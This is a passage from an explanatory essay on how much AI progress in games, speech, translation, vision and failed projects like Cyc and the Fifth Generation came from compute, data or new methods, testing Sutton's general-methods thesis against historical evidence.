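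*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which includes the Swedish figure, attributes about half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one stone a year for three decades. (A stone is one extra piece that the weaker player starts with as a handicap.) Grace describes the chess estimates as very noisy. Levy and Newborn had earlier matched each extra ply of search between 1978 and 1989 with a 200-point rise in the best programs' ratings. As Grace observes, this would leave almost nothing for software to have contributed in eleven years. That is hard to believe, which is one reason to doubt that hardware's share was much larger than half.

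Outside games, Grace found a similar mixture. Hardware accounted for about half of the progress in a set of physics simulations. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power rose ten-thousand-fold in the same period, and Grace could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware. Solvers for mixed integer programming, a kind of planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year from software alone. Programs for SAT, the logic problem in Fichte and colleagues' experiment, improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions. In machine learning, accuracy was rising more and more slowly. The fastest rates mostly come from examples that people chose because progress had been fast. For instance, one report on simulating magnetic materials credits faster computers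 with a thousandfold gain between 1970 and 1995 and algorithms with a further ten-million-fold, but it was written to argue for funding such simulations.

Thompson and colleagues' main conclusion is that each equal step in performance needed compute to grow by the same factor. Economists usually assume instead that output follows a power law in its inputs. A chess program needs ten times the compute to gain 242 points and a hundred times to gain 484.

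In games, however, this conclusion depends on the scale used to measure performance. Elo is logarithmic, and 242 points multiply a player's odds of winning by four. Measured in odds, performance follows a power law, rising as compute to the power of 0.6. Weather forecasting provides better evidence for Thompson and colleagues' conclusion, because performance there has a natural unit. Ten times the compute reduced the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit, whether the original computer was small or large.

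### New programs on old machines

As in the SAT experiment, swapping programs and machines from different years avoids some of these problems. *Measuring hardware overhang* slowed down Stockfish 8, a program rated at about 3,400 Elo points on 2020 hardware, to see how it would have played on older machines. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, it still reached about 3,000, well above any human player's rating, with the power of an ordinary 1997 PC. It fell to Kasparov's level only on a 486 PC of a kind available in 1994. Better software was estimated to be worth about a hundredfold increase in compute, or ten years of hardware progress.

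The difference from Deep Blue is far larger. Hsu's conversion makes Deep Blue equivalent to a computer doing about 8 trillion operations per second, while a 100 MHz 486 does at most about 100 million, or 80,000 times fewer. This exaggerates what software contributed, because Deep Blue's chips did much of their work in ways that would have been wasteful on an ordinary processor. Still, beating Kasparov required less hardware than Deep Blue had. Somebody with the right program could have done it several years earlier on a desktop computer.

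It is less clear whether anyone could have written that program at the time. A developer with a fast machine can play thousands of test games to check whether a small change helps, and may also choose methods that work well only on fast machines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* announced prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments to measure the second effect. If modern programs are much better than old ones on modern hardware but only slightly better on old hardware, much of what looks like software progress is adaptation to bigger computers. Stockfish 8's strength on a 486 suggests that adaptation does not explain all of the software progress in chess. But *Measuring hardware overhang* also reports that chess programs with neural networks lose more strength than classical ones on slower machines, so the effect probably matters more for recent software.

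Grace compares two versions of Rybka, the best program of 2006, on equal hardware. Rybka 4.1, released several years after Rybka 1.1, was rated about 200 points higher. On the historical line relating rating to compute, a gain of that size corresponds to nearly seven times the compute.

### Why Go needed a different method

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Chess has 400 possible positions after one move by each side, and Go has about 130,000. As late as 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go.

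The number of possible moves made Go harder to search than chess. By the arithmetic above, a computer a thousand times as fast gains 2.5 plies in Go, compared with 3.9 in chess. The larger problem was that nobody had a good evaluation function for Go, so a deeper search still chose between bad estimates. In chess, just counting pieces gives a rough estimate of who is winning. In Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on whether the group they belong to will survive, which may not become clear for dozens of moves. In the 1990s the best programs competed for prizes against strong teenage players, who gave them very large handicaps. One year's record was a win with a 17-stone advantage, and the next record was a win with 13.

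Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006, replaced the evaluation function with statistics. The program repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. It follows the moves that look most promising until it reaches a position it has not tried.
2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. From there it plays the game to the end with random or nearly random moves, which is called a playout.
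4. It records who won in every position along the way.

A finished game of Go is easy to score, so the program needs no judgement about unfinished ones. To decide which move to try next, many programs give each move a score such as

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts that began with this move, w the number of those it won, N the total number of playouts from the position, and c a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. If one move has won 60 of 100 playouts and another 5 of 10, then with c equal to 1 the scores are about 0.82 and 1.19, and the program tries the second one next. If that move keeps losing, its score soon drops and the program returns to the first.

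The improvement was immediate. Thompson and colleagues report that the new method allowed a program to reach the level of an advanced amateur, though on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. Hardware did not suddenly improve in 2006, so this step came mainly from an idea. But the idea also gave Go programs a way to use more compute, because the average result of many thousands of random games, or playouts, is a much better guide to a position than the result of one. In experiments that Grace collected, each doubling of the number of playouts added around 100 Elo points, with the gain shrinking at higher levels. Better methods also continued to matter. The leading program MoGo needed only 64 playouts per move to match a weaker program, FatMan, that used 1,024.

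### Learned evaluation in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. One network learned from records of expert games which moves a strong player would consider, so the search could ignore most of the 250 or so legal moves. A second network, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated the probability of winning from a given position. This was the evaluation function that Go programs had lacked, and no programmer had to write down what makes a position good. In 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one.

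Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo also had at least 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power during play. The true figure may be much higher, because they counted AlphaGo's specialised AI chips conservatively. Deep Blue's method would not have won at Go with that hardware, because 7,500 times the compute adds a little over three plies to a Go search, and the program would still have had no good way to judge the positions where the search stopped. But AlphaGo's networks would have been impractical to train on 1997 hardware, so the new method also depended on the increase in computing power.

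AlphaZero, a later program that also learned chess, learned without human games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes the process. At first, an untrained network suggests moves at random. A tree search looks ahead from these suggestions and finds somewhat better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays games against itself with the better moves, and training then adjusts the network to choose moves more like those of the search and to predict who will win. The next search starts with a better network and finds even better moves, so the cycle can continue until the program plays better than any human.

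The new idea was to use search to train the network. This also removed a limit on scale, because AlphaGo had needed expert games to begin learning, and the number of recorded games is limited. AlphaZero generates its own examples, so a developer with more compute can produce more data. This works because the rules of a board game determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won, and few other problems have such exact rules.

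These programs are stronger evidence for Sutton's general-methods claim than Deep Blue is, since AlphaZero contains far less human knowledge of chess and plays better. But they are poor evidence that compute alone drives progress. Go programs ran on faster and faster machines throughout the 1990s without approaching professional strength, and it was new methods that eventually enabled them to use compute to play well.

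### Training more or searching more

AlphaZero can use compute in training or while it plays. Jones compared the two in Hex, a game where two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect a pair of opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and works on boards of any size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and had pairs of snapshots play each other 1,024 times.

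Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the same win rate occurs in a much simpler contest, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Each step up in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold, and results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well.

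This regularity holds in some other games but not all. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar power laws for AlphaZero in Connect Four and Pentago. But Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that networks above a certain size played worse in checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. These networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings. Checkers and Oware games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions recur often in the training data. The larger networks became better at these positions, which matter little, and worse at the early ones that decide the game.

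To compare training with search, Jones took networks trained on the 9 by 9 board and let them examine between 1 and 512 positions per move. A program with ten times as much training compute could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute during play. Jones had thought of compute during play as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's later explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

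Whether to use more computing for training or for search depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes T units of computing and all the searching the program will ever do takes P. Training ten times as long adds 9T and saves fourteen-fifteenths of P, so it reduces the total once P is more than about ten times T. It therefore makes sense to search more for a single match and train more for millions of games. Developers of language models later faced the same choice. In Hex, extra training stops saving computing once the program searches only a single position.

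## Learning from data in speech, translation and images

Unlike AlphaZero, a program that learns to recognise speech, translate or identify what a photograph shows cannot produce its own training examples. It needs examples from people, such as recordings with transcripts, translated documents or labelled pictures. These fields therefore need data as well as computing power, and data can run short even when computers are fast.

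### Harpy and the speech contest of the 1970s

One of Sutton's four cases is the speech programme that DARPA funded from 1971 to 1976. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the systems built at Carnegie Mellon University, including Harpy, which won. The goal was a program that could follow continuous speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, while misunderstanding fewer than 10 percent of sentences. The program could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

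Carnegie Mellon's first system, Hearsay-I, divided the work among modules with knowledge of sounds, grammar and meaning. Each module generated guesses and checked those of the others. When the topic was chess, for example, the meaning module used the position on the board to reject sentences that made no sense. A second system, Dragon, put all this knowledge into a single hidden Markov model, a statistical method that later dominated speech recognition.

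A hidden Markov model treats a word as a series of states, roughly one for each sound. At each step the model produces a short slice of sound from its current state, then stays there or moves to the next state. The recogniser has only the slices, so it must work out which series of states most probably produced them. Take the word "no", with one state for *n* and one for *o*, and a recording of three slices. Suppose the model stays in *n* with probability 0.6, moves to *o* with probability 0.4, and never leaves *o*. Suppose also that the probability of the first slice is 0.6 if it came from *n*, that of the second is 0.5 from *n* and 0.2 from *o*, and that of the third is 0.7 from *o*. If the word starts in *n* and ends in *o*, there are two possible paths:

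*n, n, o*: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.050

*n, o, o*: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.034

The vowel therefore probably began in the third slice. The program repeats this calculation for other words and chooses the word with the most probable path. A long recording has far too many paths to list, but the program only has to store the most probable path into each state after each slice, because a less probable path into the same state can never become the more probable one later. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the recording.

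A training program can estimate the probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to write down what an *n* sounds like. The program starts with rough guesses, estimates which slices belong to which state, recalculates the probabilities from that division, and repeats the last two steps until the probabilities settle.

Reddy gives these results for the Carnegie Mellon systems:

| System | Test | Errors | Instructions per second of speech |
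|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I | various tasks | 69% of sentences contained an error | 3–15 million |
| Dragon | various tasks | 51% of sentences contained an error | 14–50 million |
| Harpy | 1,011-word task | 5% of sentences misunderstood | about a tenth of the 300 million allowed |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011-word task | 16% of sentences misunderstood | 2–20 times as many as Harpy |

Harpy kept Dragon's single network, in which every path was an allowed pronunciation of an allowed sentence, but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. Harpy used beam search, keeping only the paths that were nearly as good as the best one at each step, whereas Dragon explored every path. In his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Bruce Lowerre reports that Harpy learned its sound patterns and pronunciations partly from recordings. Its network also contained a fixed grammar and rules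 for how neighbouring words run together.

This record only partly supports Sutton, who wrote that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models won the contest by doing much more computation. Dragon beat Hearsay-I that way. But Harpy lacked some of the probabilities that made Dragon statistical, contained much human knowledge, and needed less computation than Hearsay-II. Reddy concluded the opposite, that adding knowledge could make a system both faster and more accurate. Harpy fits Sutton's argument better as an example of search, because one search through one network beat an elaborate arrangement of modules. Its advantage over the other Carnegie Mellon systems came mainly from ideas, since the same group built them all within a few years.

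Harpy also used an easy grammar. Hearsay-II got 16 percent of sentences wrong with that grammar and 42 percent with a more complex one. Reddy acknowledged that Harpy's network took a lot of memory and would be hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words.

### IBM and the demand for more speech

Hidden Markov models took over speech recognition in the 1980s, partly through the work of Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM. The group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recording A, the program looks for the string of words W with the highest value of

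P(W) × P(A | W)

The first factor, the language model, is the probability that somebody would say those words. The second, the acoustic model, is the probability that those words would produce that recording, and a hidden Markov model supplies it. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, so the choice between them depends on the language model. *Efficient Search Techniques in LVCSR* (1996) says the statistical approach is attractive because it avoids the need to build extraordinary amounts of complex information into a system by hand.

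Both factors improve with more examples. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, IBM's Robert Mercer said in 1985 that "There is no data like more data," which became the field's motto.

Moore's *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001) estimated how much training data speech programs would need. Programs of the time made about ten times as many errors as people. Moore used published results for a system that transcribed news broadcasts, trained on up to 140 hours of speech. The percentage of words it got wrong fell by about four points with each tenfold increase in training data. If this trend continued, 10,000 hours, about as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard, would still leave 12 percent of the words wrong. Getting close to zero would take up to 10 million hours, or a hundred lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that the field needed models that learned more from each hour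 of speech.

He was probably right. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported a system that got about 6 percent of the words in telephone conversations wrong, roughly the same as professional transcribers. It had trained on around 2,000 hours of speech. Telephone calls are a different task from news broadcasts, but on Moore's line an error rate of 6 percent would take roughly 300,000 hours, about 150 times as many. Speech recognition had adopted a new method, hidden Markov models, in the 1970s, and then improved steadily for about two decades with more data and faster computers. The large neural networks in the 2016 system made better use of the data, but they did far more arithmetic for each hour of speech.

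### A thousand times more text

In most of this history, data, computers and methods improved together, but Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft kept the methods fixed and changed only the amount of text. They wanted to improve a grammar checker, and before designing better algorithms, they tested how existing ones performed when trained on much more text.

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) measured how accurately programs choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so a program can hide the word, guess it and check. Researchers had usually trained such programs on a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news, scientific abstracts, literature and other sources, trained four simple learning programs on increasing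 amounts of this text, and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training text, and it was still rising at a billion words.

They also tried training on text that came without the right answers. Ten versions of a program, already trained on a million words, labelled new text, and the programs then learned from the cases on which all ten agreed. The table gives the accuracy for two pairs of words.

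| Training text | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with the right answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| the same, plus text the programs labelled themselves (best result) | 97.2% | 83.4% |
| 1 billion words with the right answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The billion words removed about two-thirds of the errors for the first pair and almost half for the second. Text that the programs had labelled themselves helped much less, and too much of it made them worse. Correct labels were free for this task but not for most others. Banko and Brill, in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, estimated that checking by hand the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million.

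In the second paper, the worst of five learners, given about 20 million words, did better than the best one given 1 million. But the choice of algorithm still mattered. The simplest learner, which only counted the words just before and after the gap, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Experiments on small collections could therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Similarly, combining the votes of several learners improved accuracy with very little text but reduced it with the largest amount.

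More text could not fix every error. In a sample of the errors that one learner still made after training on a billion words, 57 percent involved words it had seen too rarely, so more text might help. Another 42 percent were cases where the nearby words were not enough to determine the right answer, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", and these needed a better method. Compute could also be a limit, since one of the five learners could not run on more than 100 million words.

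### Statistical translation

IBM researchers applied the same approach to translation around 1990. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). The language model P(e) gives higher values to good English, and the translation model P(f | e) gives higher values to English that matches the French.

A patent application by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, explains one of IBM's translation models. The model uses four kinds of probability: that "hello" becomes "bonjour", that "hello" becomes two French words instead of one, that the fifth word moves to third place, and that the translation contains a word with no counterpart in the original. A program could calculate these by counting if somebody had marked which words correspond in thousands of translated sentences.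 Nobody had, so the program learns the correspondences and the probabilities together. Suppose one sentence pair is "blue house" and "maison bleue", and another is "house" and "maison". At first "blue" could correspond to either French word. The second pair makes "maison" the likely partner of "house", which leaves "bleue" for "blue". The program goes through the sentences repeatedly, each time matching words using its current probabilities and then updating the probabilities from those matches. IBM took its sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which publishes them in English and French.

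Franz Och, who led Google's translation research, told Xconomy in *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that the pioneers of this approach came from speech recognition, where people already knew that learning from recordings was easier than writing out all the rules. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) reports that translation systems with hand-written rules were still competing with statistical ones in 2006, when Systran entered one in the field's first annual workshop contest.

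The language model was the easiest part of a translation system to enlarge, because it needed only ordinary text in one language. The usual kind counted n-grams, or sequences of n words. If a translation contains a sequence that the training text lacks, the program may choose a worse translation. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) gives the example of a system that wrote "press statements of controversial" because "controversial press statements" never occurred in its training text.

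Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in a paper also called *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens, which produced up to 300 billion n-grams. The standard ways of estimating probabilities for rare sequences required too much computation at that size, so they used a cruder one that they called Stupid Backoff. To score a word after some earlier words, it uses

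score = (count of the earlier words followed by this word) / (count of the earlier words)

If the full sequence never occurs, Stupid Backoff drops the first of the earlier words, tries again and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty. The scores do not add up to one, so they are not real probabilities, but calculating them takes little more than counting. With enough text, the method worked almost as well as more careful methods.

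According to Monz, each doubling of news text added about 0.5 points to a translation system's BLEU score, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely its word sequences match those of human translators. Each doubling of general web text added about 0.15 points. A thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would therefore add about 5 points with news text but only about 1.5 with web text.

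As Sutton's argument predicts, adding grammatical categories, such as noun and adjective, had usually helped translation programs less when they had more training text. Monz found a better way to use these categories, with a separate small model for each word. In translation from Arabic, this raised the score on news by about one point over a strong system, which is about the gain expected from doubling the news text twice at the rate above.

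More computing power made the larger language models possible, but most of the improvement that Brants and colleagues measured came from having more text to count. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* describes how the company enlarged its training text tenfold three times, to about a trillion words from public web pages, and then published the counts for other researchers. Millions of people had put those pages on the web for their own reasons.

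### The argument for data over theory

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google generalized from this experience in 2009. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* they wrote that simple models with a lot of data "invariably" beat more elaborate models with less. They argued that speech recognition and translation had succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, leaving behind huge numbers of examples. They advised researchers to look for other tasks with such data instead of hoping that somebody would pay experts to label examples. Pereira (2009), introducing the article, urged researchers to stop acting as if their goal were "extremely elegant theories".

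Their argument resembles Sutton's, but the scarce resource is data rather than compute. They compared simple and elaborate models at different amounts of data and did not claim that the winning method was the one that could use the most compute. An n-gram model benefits little from extra compute, because once a program has counted every sequence in its text, a faster computer can speed up its answers but not improve them.

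In 2016 Google replaced its statistical translation system with a neural network, and reported that translation errors fell by about 60 percent on several major language pairs. The network was more elaborate and did far more arithmetic for each sentence. It learned from translated sentences and did not need the enormous n-gram counts. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira were right that learning from huge collections would beat hand-written rules, but "invariably" was too strong, and they were wrong that the models could stay simple.

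### ImageNet and AlexNet

Computer vision lacked a large collection of labelled examples until Fei-Fei Li's group released ImageNet in 2009. They gathered photographs from the web and paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check what each one contained. By 2012 the collection had more than 15 million pictures in about 22,000 categories. An annual contest used 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, to train programs. A program could make five guesses for each test picture and was wrong if none matched the label.

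In 2010 and 2011, the winning programs in the ImageNet contest relied on hand-designed features and had error rates of 28 and 26 percent. In 2012 AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, while the runner-up had 26.2. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), describes a network with 60 million parameters that trained in under a week on two graphics chips. A single network had an error rate of about 18 percent. The usual compute figure for AlexNet covers one network, but the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven, so it used several times as much compute.

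Most of AlexNet's design was old. Backpropagation, the method for training the network, starts from the error in the answer and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. Researchers had used it widely since 1986. Convolution, which Yann LeCun combined with backpropagation at Bell Laboratories in 1989 to read handwritten digits, applies the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture. AlexNet's first layer has 96 detectors, each covering 11 by 11 points in three colours, which together have about 35,000 weights. The layer applies them at 55 by 55 positions, and would need 105 million weights if each position had its own detectors. The number of multiplications would be about the same, so convolution mainly reduces how much the network has to learn from data.

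Convolution also builds in the human knowledge that a cat looks like a cat wherever it is in the picture. Sutton acknowledges this when he writes that modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain invariances. His account fits vision well, since AlexNet learned its own edge detectors from the pictures and beat systems that used features experts had refined for years.

The newer ideas made a large network practical to train. AlexNet's artificial neurons output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs on unchanged. In a test, a smaller network using this rule reached the same training error about six times faster than one using the older, S-shaped rule. With 60 million parameters and 1.2 million pictures, AlexNet could easily have memorised its examples. To prevent this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of the pictures and used dropout, which switches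 off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each step. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so the team was using extra computing power to make up for limited data.

AlexNet's lead in 2012 came from its method, since the runner-up had the same pictures and could have bought the same graphics chips. But the method was impractical without fast hardware. At 500 million operations per second, roughly the speed of a desktop computer in 1998, training AlexNet would have taken about 30 years.

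### Could researchers in the 1990s have done it with 2012 hardware?

Researchers in the 1990s could probably have built excellent handwriting recognition systems if they had had the graphics chips of 2012, even without ImageNet. Cireşan and colleagues (2010) came close to testing this in *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They used a graphics chip to train large networks by ordinary backpropagation, without convolution, on 60,000 digits from a standard 1990s collection and slightly distorted copies of them. The error rate was 0.35 percent, a record at the time. The method and the data were both old, so most of the improvement came from computing power.

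With photographs, by contrast, a neural network needed a large collection of training pictures to beat the methods it soon replaced. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network similar to AlexNet from scratch on Caltech-101, an older collection of about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. With 30 training pictures per category, it recognised 46.5 percent of the test pictures, while a system with more traditional features recognised 84.3 percent. With the same computing power, the network reached 86.5 percent when it was first trained on the much larger ImageNet and only its last layer was trained on Caltech-101.

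Researchers in the 1990s would also have needed the newer ideas, but these are simple, and people who could train a network in days instead of decades would probably have found them. A large collection of labelled pictures would have been harder to get. Few people had digital cameras, the web was small, and there was no online marketplace where thousands of strangers would label pictures for a few cents each. A laboratory could have scanned and labelled photographs by hand, but doing this for a million photographs would have been very expensive, and there was no evidence that the project would work.

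The web and digital cameras were themselves products of cheap computing, which someone could cite to credit compute with nearly all the progress. But that argument concerns the computers and cameras that the public bought, while Sutton's thesis is about methods that use more computation, and the labels came from people.

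## Projects that more computing power did not rescue

Programs for Go, speech and images made good use of faster computers once researchers had found a suitable method and enough examples. Several other large AI projects got bigger machines, more money or more hand-entered knowledge but achieved far less than their supporters had hoped, for technical reasons that differed from case to case.

### Combinatorial explosion and the Lighthill report

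Many early programs worked by trying possibilities. To prove a theorem, a program could start from a list of axioms, apply the rules of logic in every possible way and check whether the theorem had appeared. If ten rules apply at each step and the proof takes 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences to try. A computer that tries a million per second needs about three million years. A computer a million times as fast needs about three years, but it would need about 30 billion years for a 30-step proof. Because of this growth, called the combinatorial explosion, each tenfold increase in speed lets the program find proofs only one step longer.

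In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who had spent two months studying the field as an outsider. The report blames many of AI's disappointments on a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. In theorem proving, this explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when programmers had put in detailed knowledge of the problem. DENDRAL, for example, used chemists' expertise to work out the structure of molecules. Terry Winograd's program could converse about blocks on a table, but it ran slowly even on a large computer, and Lighthill expected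 the explosion to prevent it from being extended to a much wider world. British academics and funding bodies lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. In the example above, a heuristic that cut the ten choices at each step to two would leave about a million sequences for a 20-step proof, which the computer could check in one second. Without the heuristic, a computer would have to be a hundred trillion times as fast to finish in the same time. McCarthy did admit that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics.

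Lighthill concluded from 25 years of research that general methods disappoint and expert knowledge works, which is almost the opposite of Sutton's lesson. This was a fair description of the programs of 1973 but a poor guide to later ones. For example, he thought that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by 1989 a neural network was reading handwritten digits.

Machine theorem proving has since revived, but without exhaustive search. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent AI results, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The AI systems behind such work used enormous amounts of compute to learn which steps are worth trying. With ten choices per step, even a trillionfold increase in speed since 1973 would have let exhaustive search find proofs only 12 steps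 longer.

### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for a large test of whether faster logical reasoning would produce useful AI. Its Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost ¥54 billion ($417 million), according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). An institute called ICOT ran the project, and its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core of future computing. In logic programming, people write facts and rules, such as "Anna is Ben's mother" and "a mother is a parent", and the computer infers that Anna is Ben's parent. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), by ICOT's director, Fuchi, names advanced translation systems as a typical application.

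ICOT met its technical goals. It built machines with about 1,000 processors in total, and *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) says that major programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of programs based on expert knowledge, gives a speed of 150 million inferences per second, within the range ICOT had planned. A previously unsolved mathematical problem took three hours on 256 processors, and *Report on ICOT* (Stickel, 1992) estimates that a single processor would have needed a month.

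But the applications remained demonstrations, and the participating computer manufacturers became disenchanted. Shapiro (1992), one of the foreign scientists who evaluated the project, thought the applications had shown that logic programming was practical but not that it was clearly better than the alternatives. He thought this was partly because ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting, without the people who might need them.

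Faster inference also did not supply the facts and rules, and even a thousand processors could not shorten the work of collecting them. ICOT's legal reasoning program predicted possible judgements in a criminal case from rules and earlier cases that people had written in a formal language. Uchida reports that to improve it, the team needed descriptions of more cases and rules. This required help from legal experts, which was harder to arrange than help from biologists.

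Meanwhile, ordinary computers were catching up with the special ones. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, says that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the project's main failure. ICOT's major software at first ran only on its own machines. When a version for standard computers appeared in 1993, it made 3.7 million inferences per second on a workstation from the American company DEC. In theory, about 40 of these workstations would have matched the 150 million.

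The project was early in one respect, because parallel processing did become the main way to supply AI with compute, though on graphics chips built for games and with programs that learn from examples. Logic programming has still not become the basis of AI, even though computers far more powerful than ICOT's are now cheap, so bad timing can't explain that part of the failure. The project is an awkward case for the claim that compute is the only consistent driver of progress, because compute for logical reasoning grew enormously but led to little new ability apart from theorem proving.

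### Hand-entered common sense in Cyc

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to expand a program's knowledge. Its staff wrote everyday facts in a logical language, for instance that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat expected that with enough of these facts the program could learn the rest by reading. By common estimates, the project took about 2,000 person-years and produced some 30 million statements. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never learned well enough from reading to replace the people writing its facts.

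The cost of arithmetic fell exponentially during those decades, while the cost of an hour of expert work did not. Adding statements to a knowledge base could also make answers harder to find. If a question takes six steps of reasoning and 20 rules look relevant at each step, there are 64 million chains of rules to consider. If the knowledge base grows until 40 rules look relevant at each step, there are about 4 billion.

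Everyday knowledge is also full of contradictions. For example, vampires exist in *Dracula* but not in biology. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction lets a program prove anything, so Cyc's engineers divided its knowledge into "microtheories", each meant to be internally consistent. This also reduced the number of rules a search had to consider, provided the program looked in the right microtheories.

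Language models later learned much of the same common sense from text that people had written for other purposes. Compute made this possible, but with a method that does not require anyone to enter the facts. Later machines would have run Cyc faster, but it would have needed just as many people to enter facts.

### Machine translation before 1966

Translation programs were limited by a lack of knowledge much earlier. By 1966, American government agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work. That year an advisory committee reported that no program could translate general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely to soon (ALPAC, 1966). The committee printed four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow", so two of them listed "onion/bow" among the plants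 taken into space. One translated the phrase for cells of various tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

In a test with physics texts, people who read unedited machine translations were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Sample sentences from a 1954 demonstration were more readable than the output of ten years later, but they were simple or specially selected. The comparison therefore shows how misleading the demonstration was and doesn't mean that the programs had got worse.

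Machine translation needed a way to work out what sentences meant more than it needed faster computers. Victor Yngve of MIT, whom ALPAC consulted, wrote that research had reached a "semantic barrier", since a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately. He thought that if automatic translation proved possible at all, advances in computers would eventually make it economical. Programs that analysed grammar had also shown that ordinary sentences have many more possible structures than people notice. Word choice adds further possibilities. If each of 20 words in a sentence has three possible translations, the sentence has about 3.5 billion versions. A faster computer could list the possibilities sooner, but it had no good way to choose among them.

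Statistical translation later used learned probabilities to choose among possible translations. Pangeanic, a translation company, notes that some American projects continued after the 1966 report, and that the older rule-based systems were still competing with statistical ones forty years later. The rule-based systems lost even though they had far faster computers by then. Machine translation was a premature goal in 1966, but more computing power alone would not have made the method of that time succeed.

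### Two limits on early neural networks

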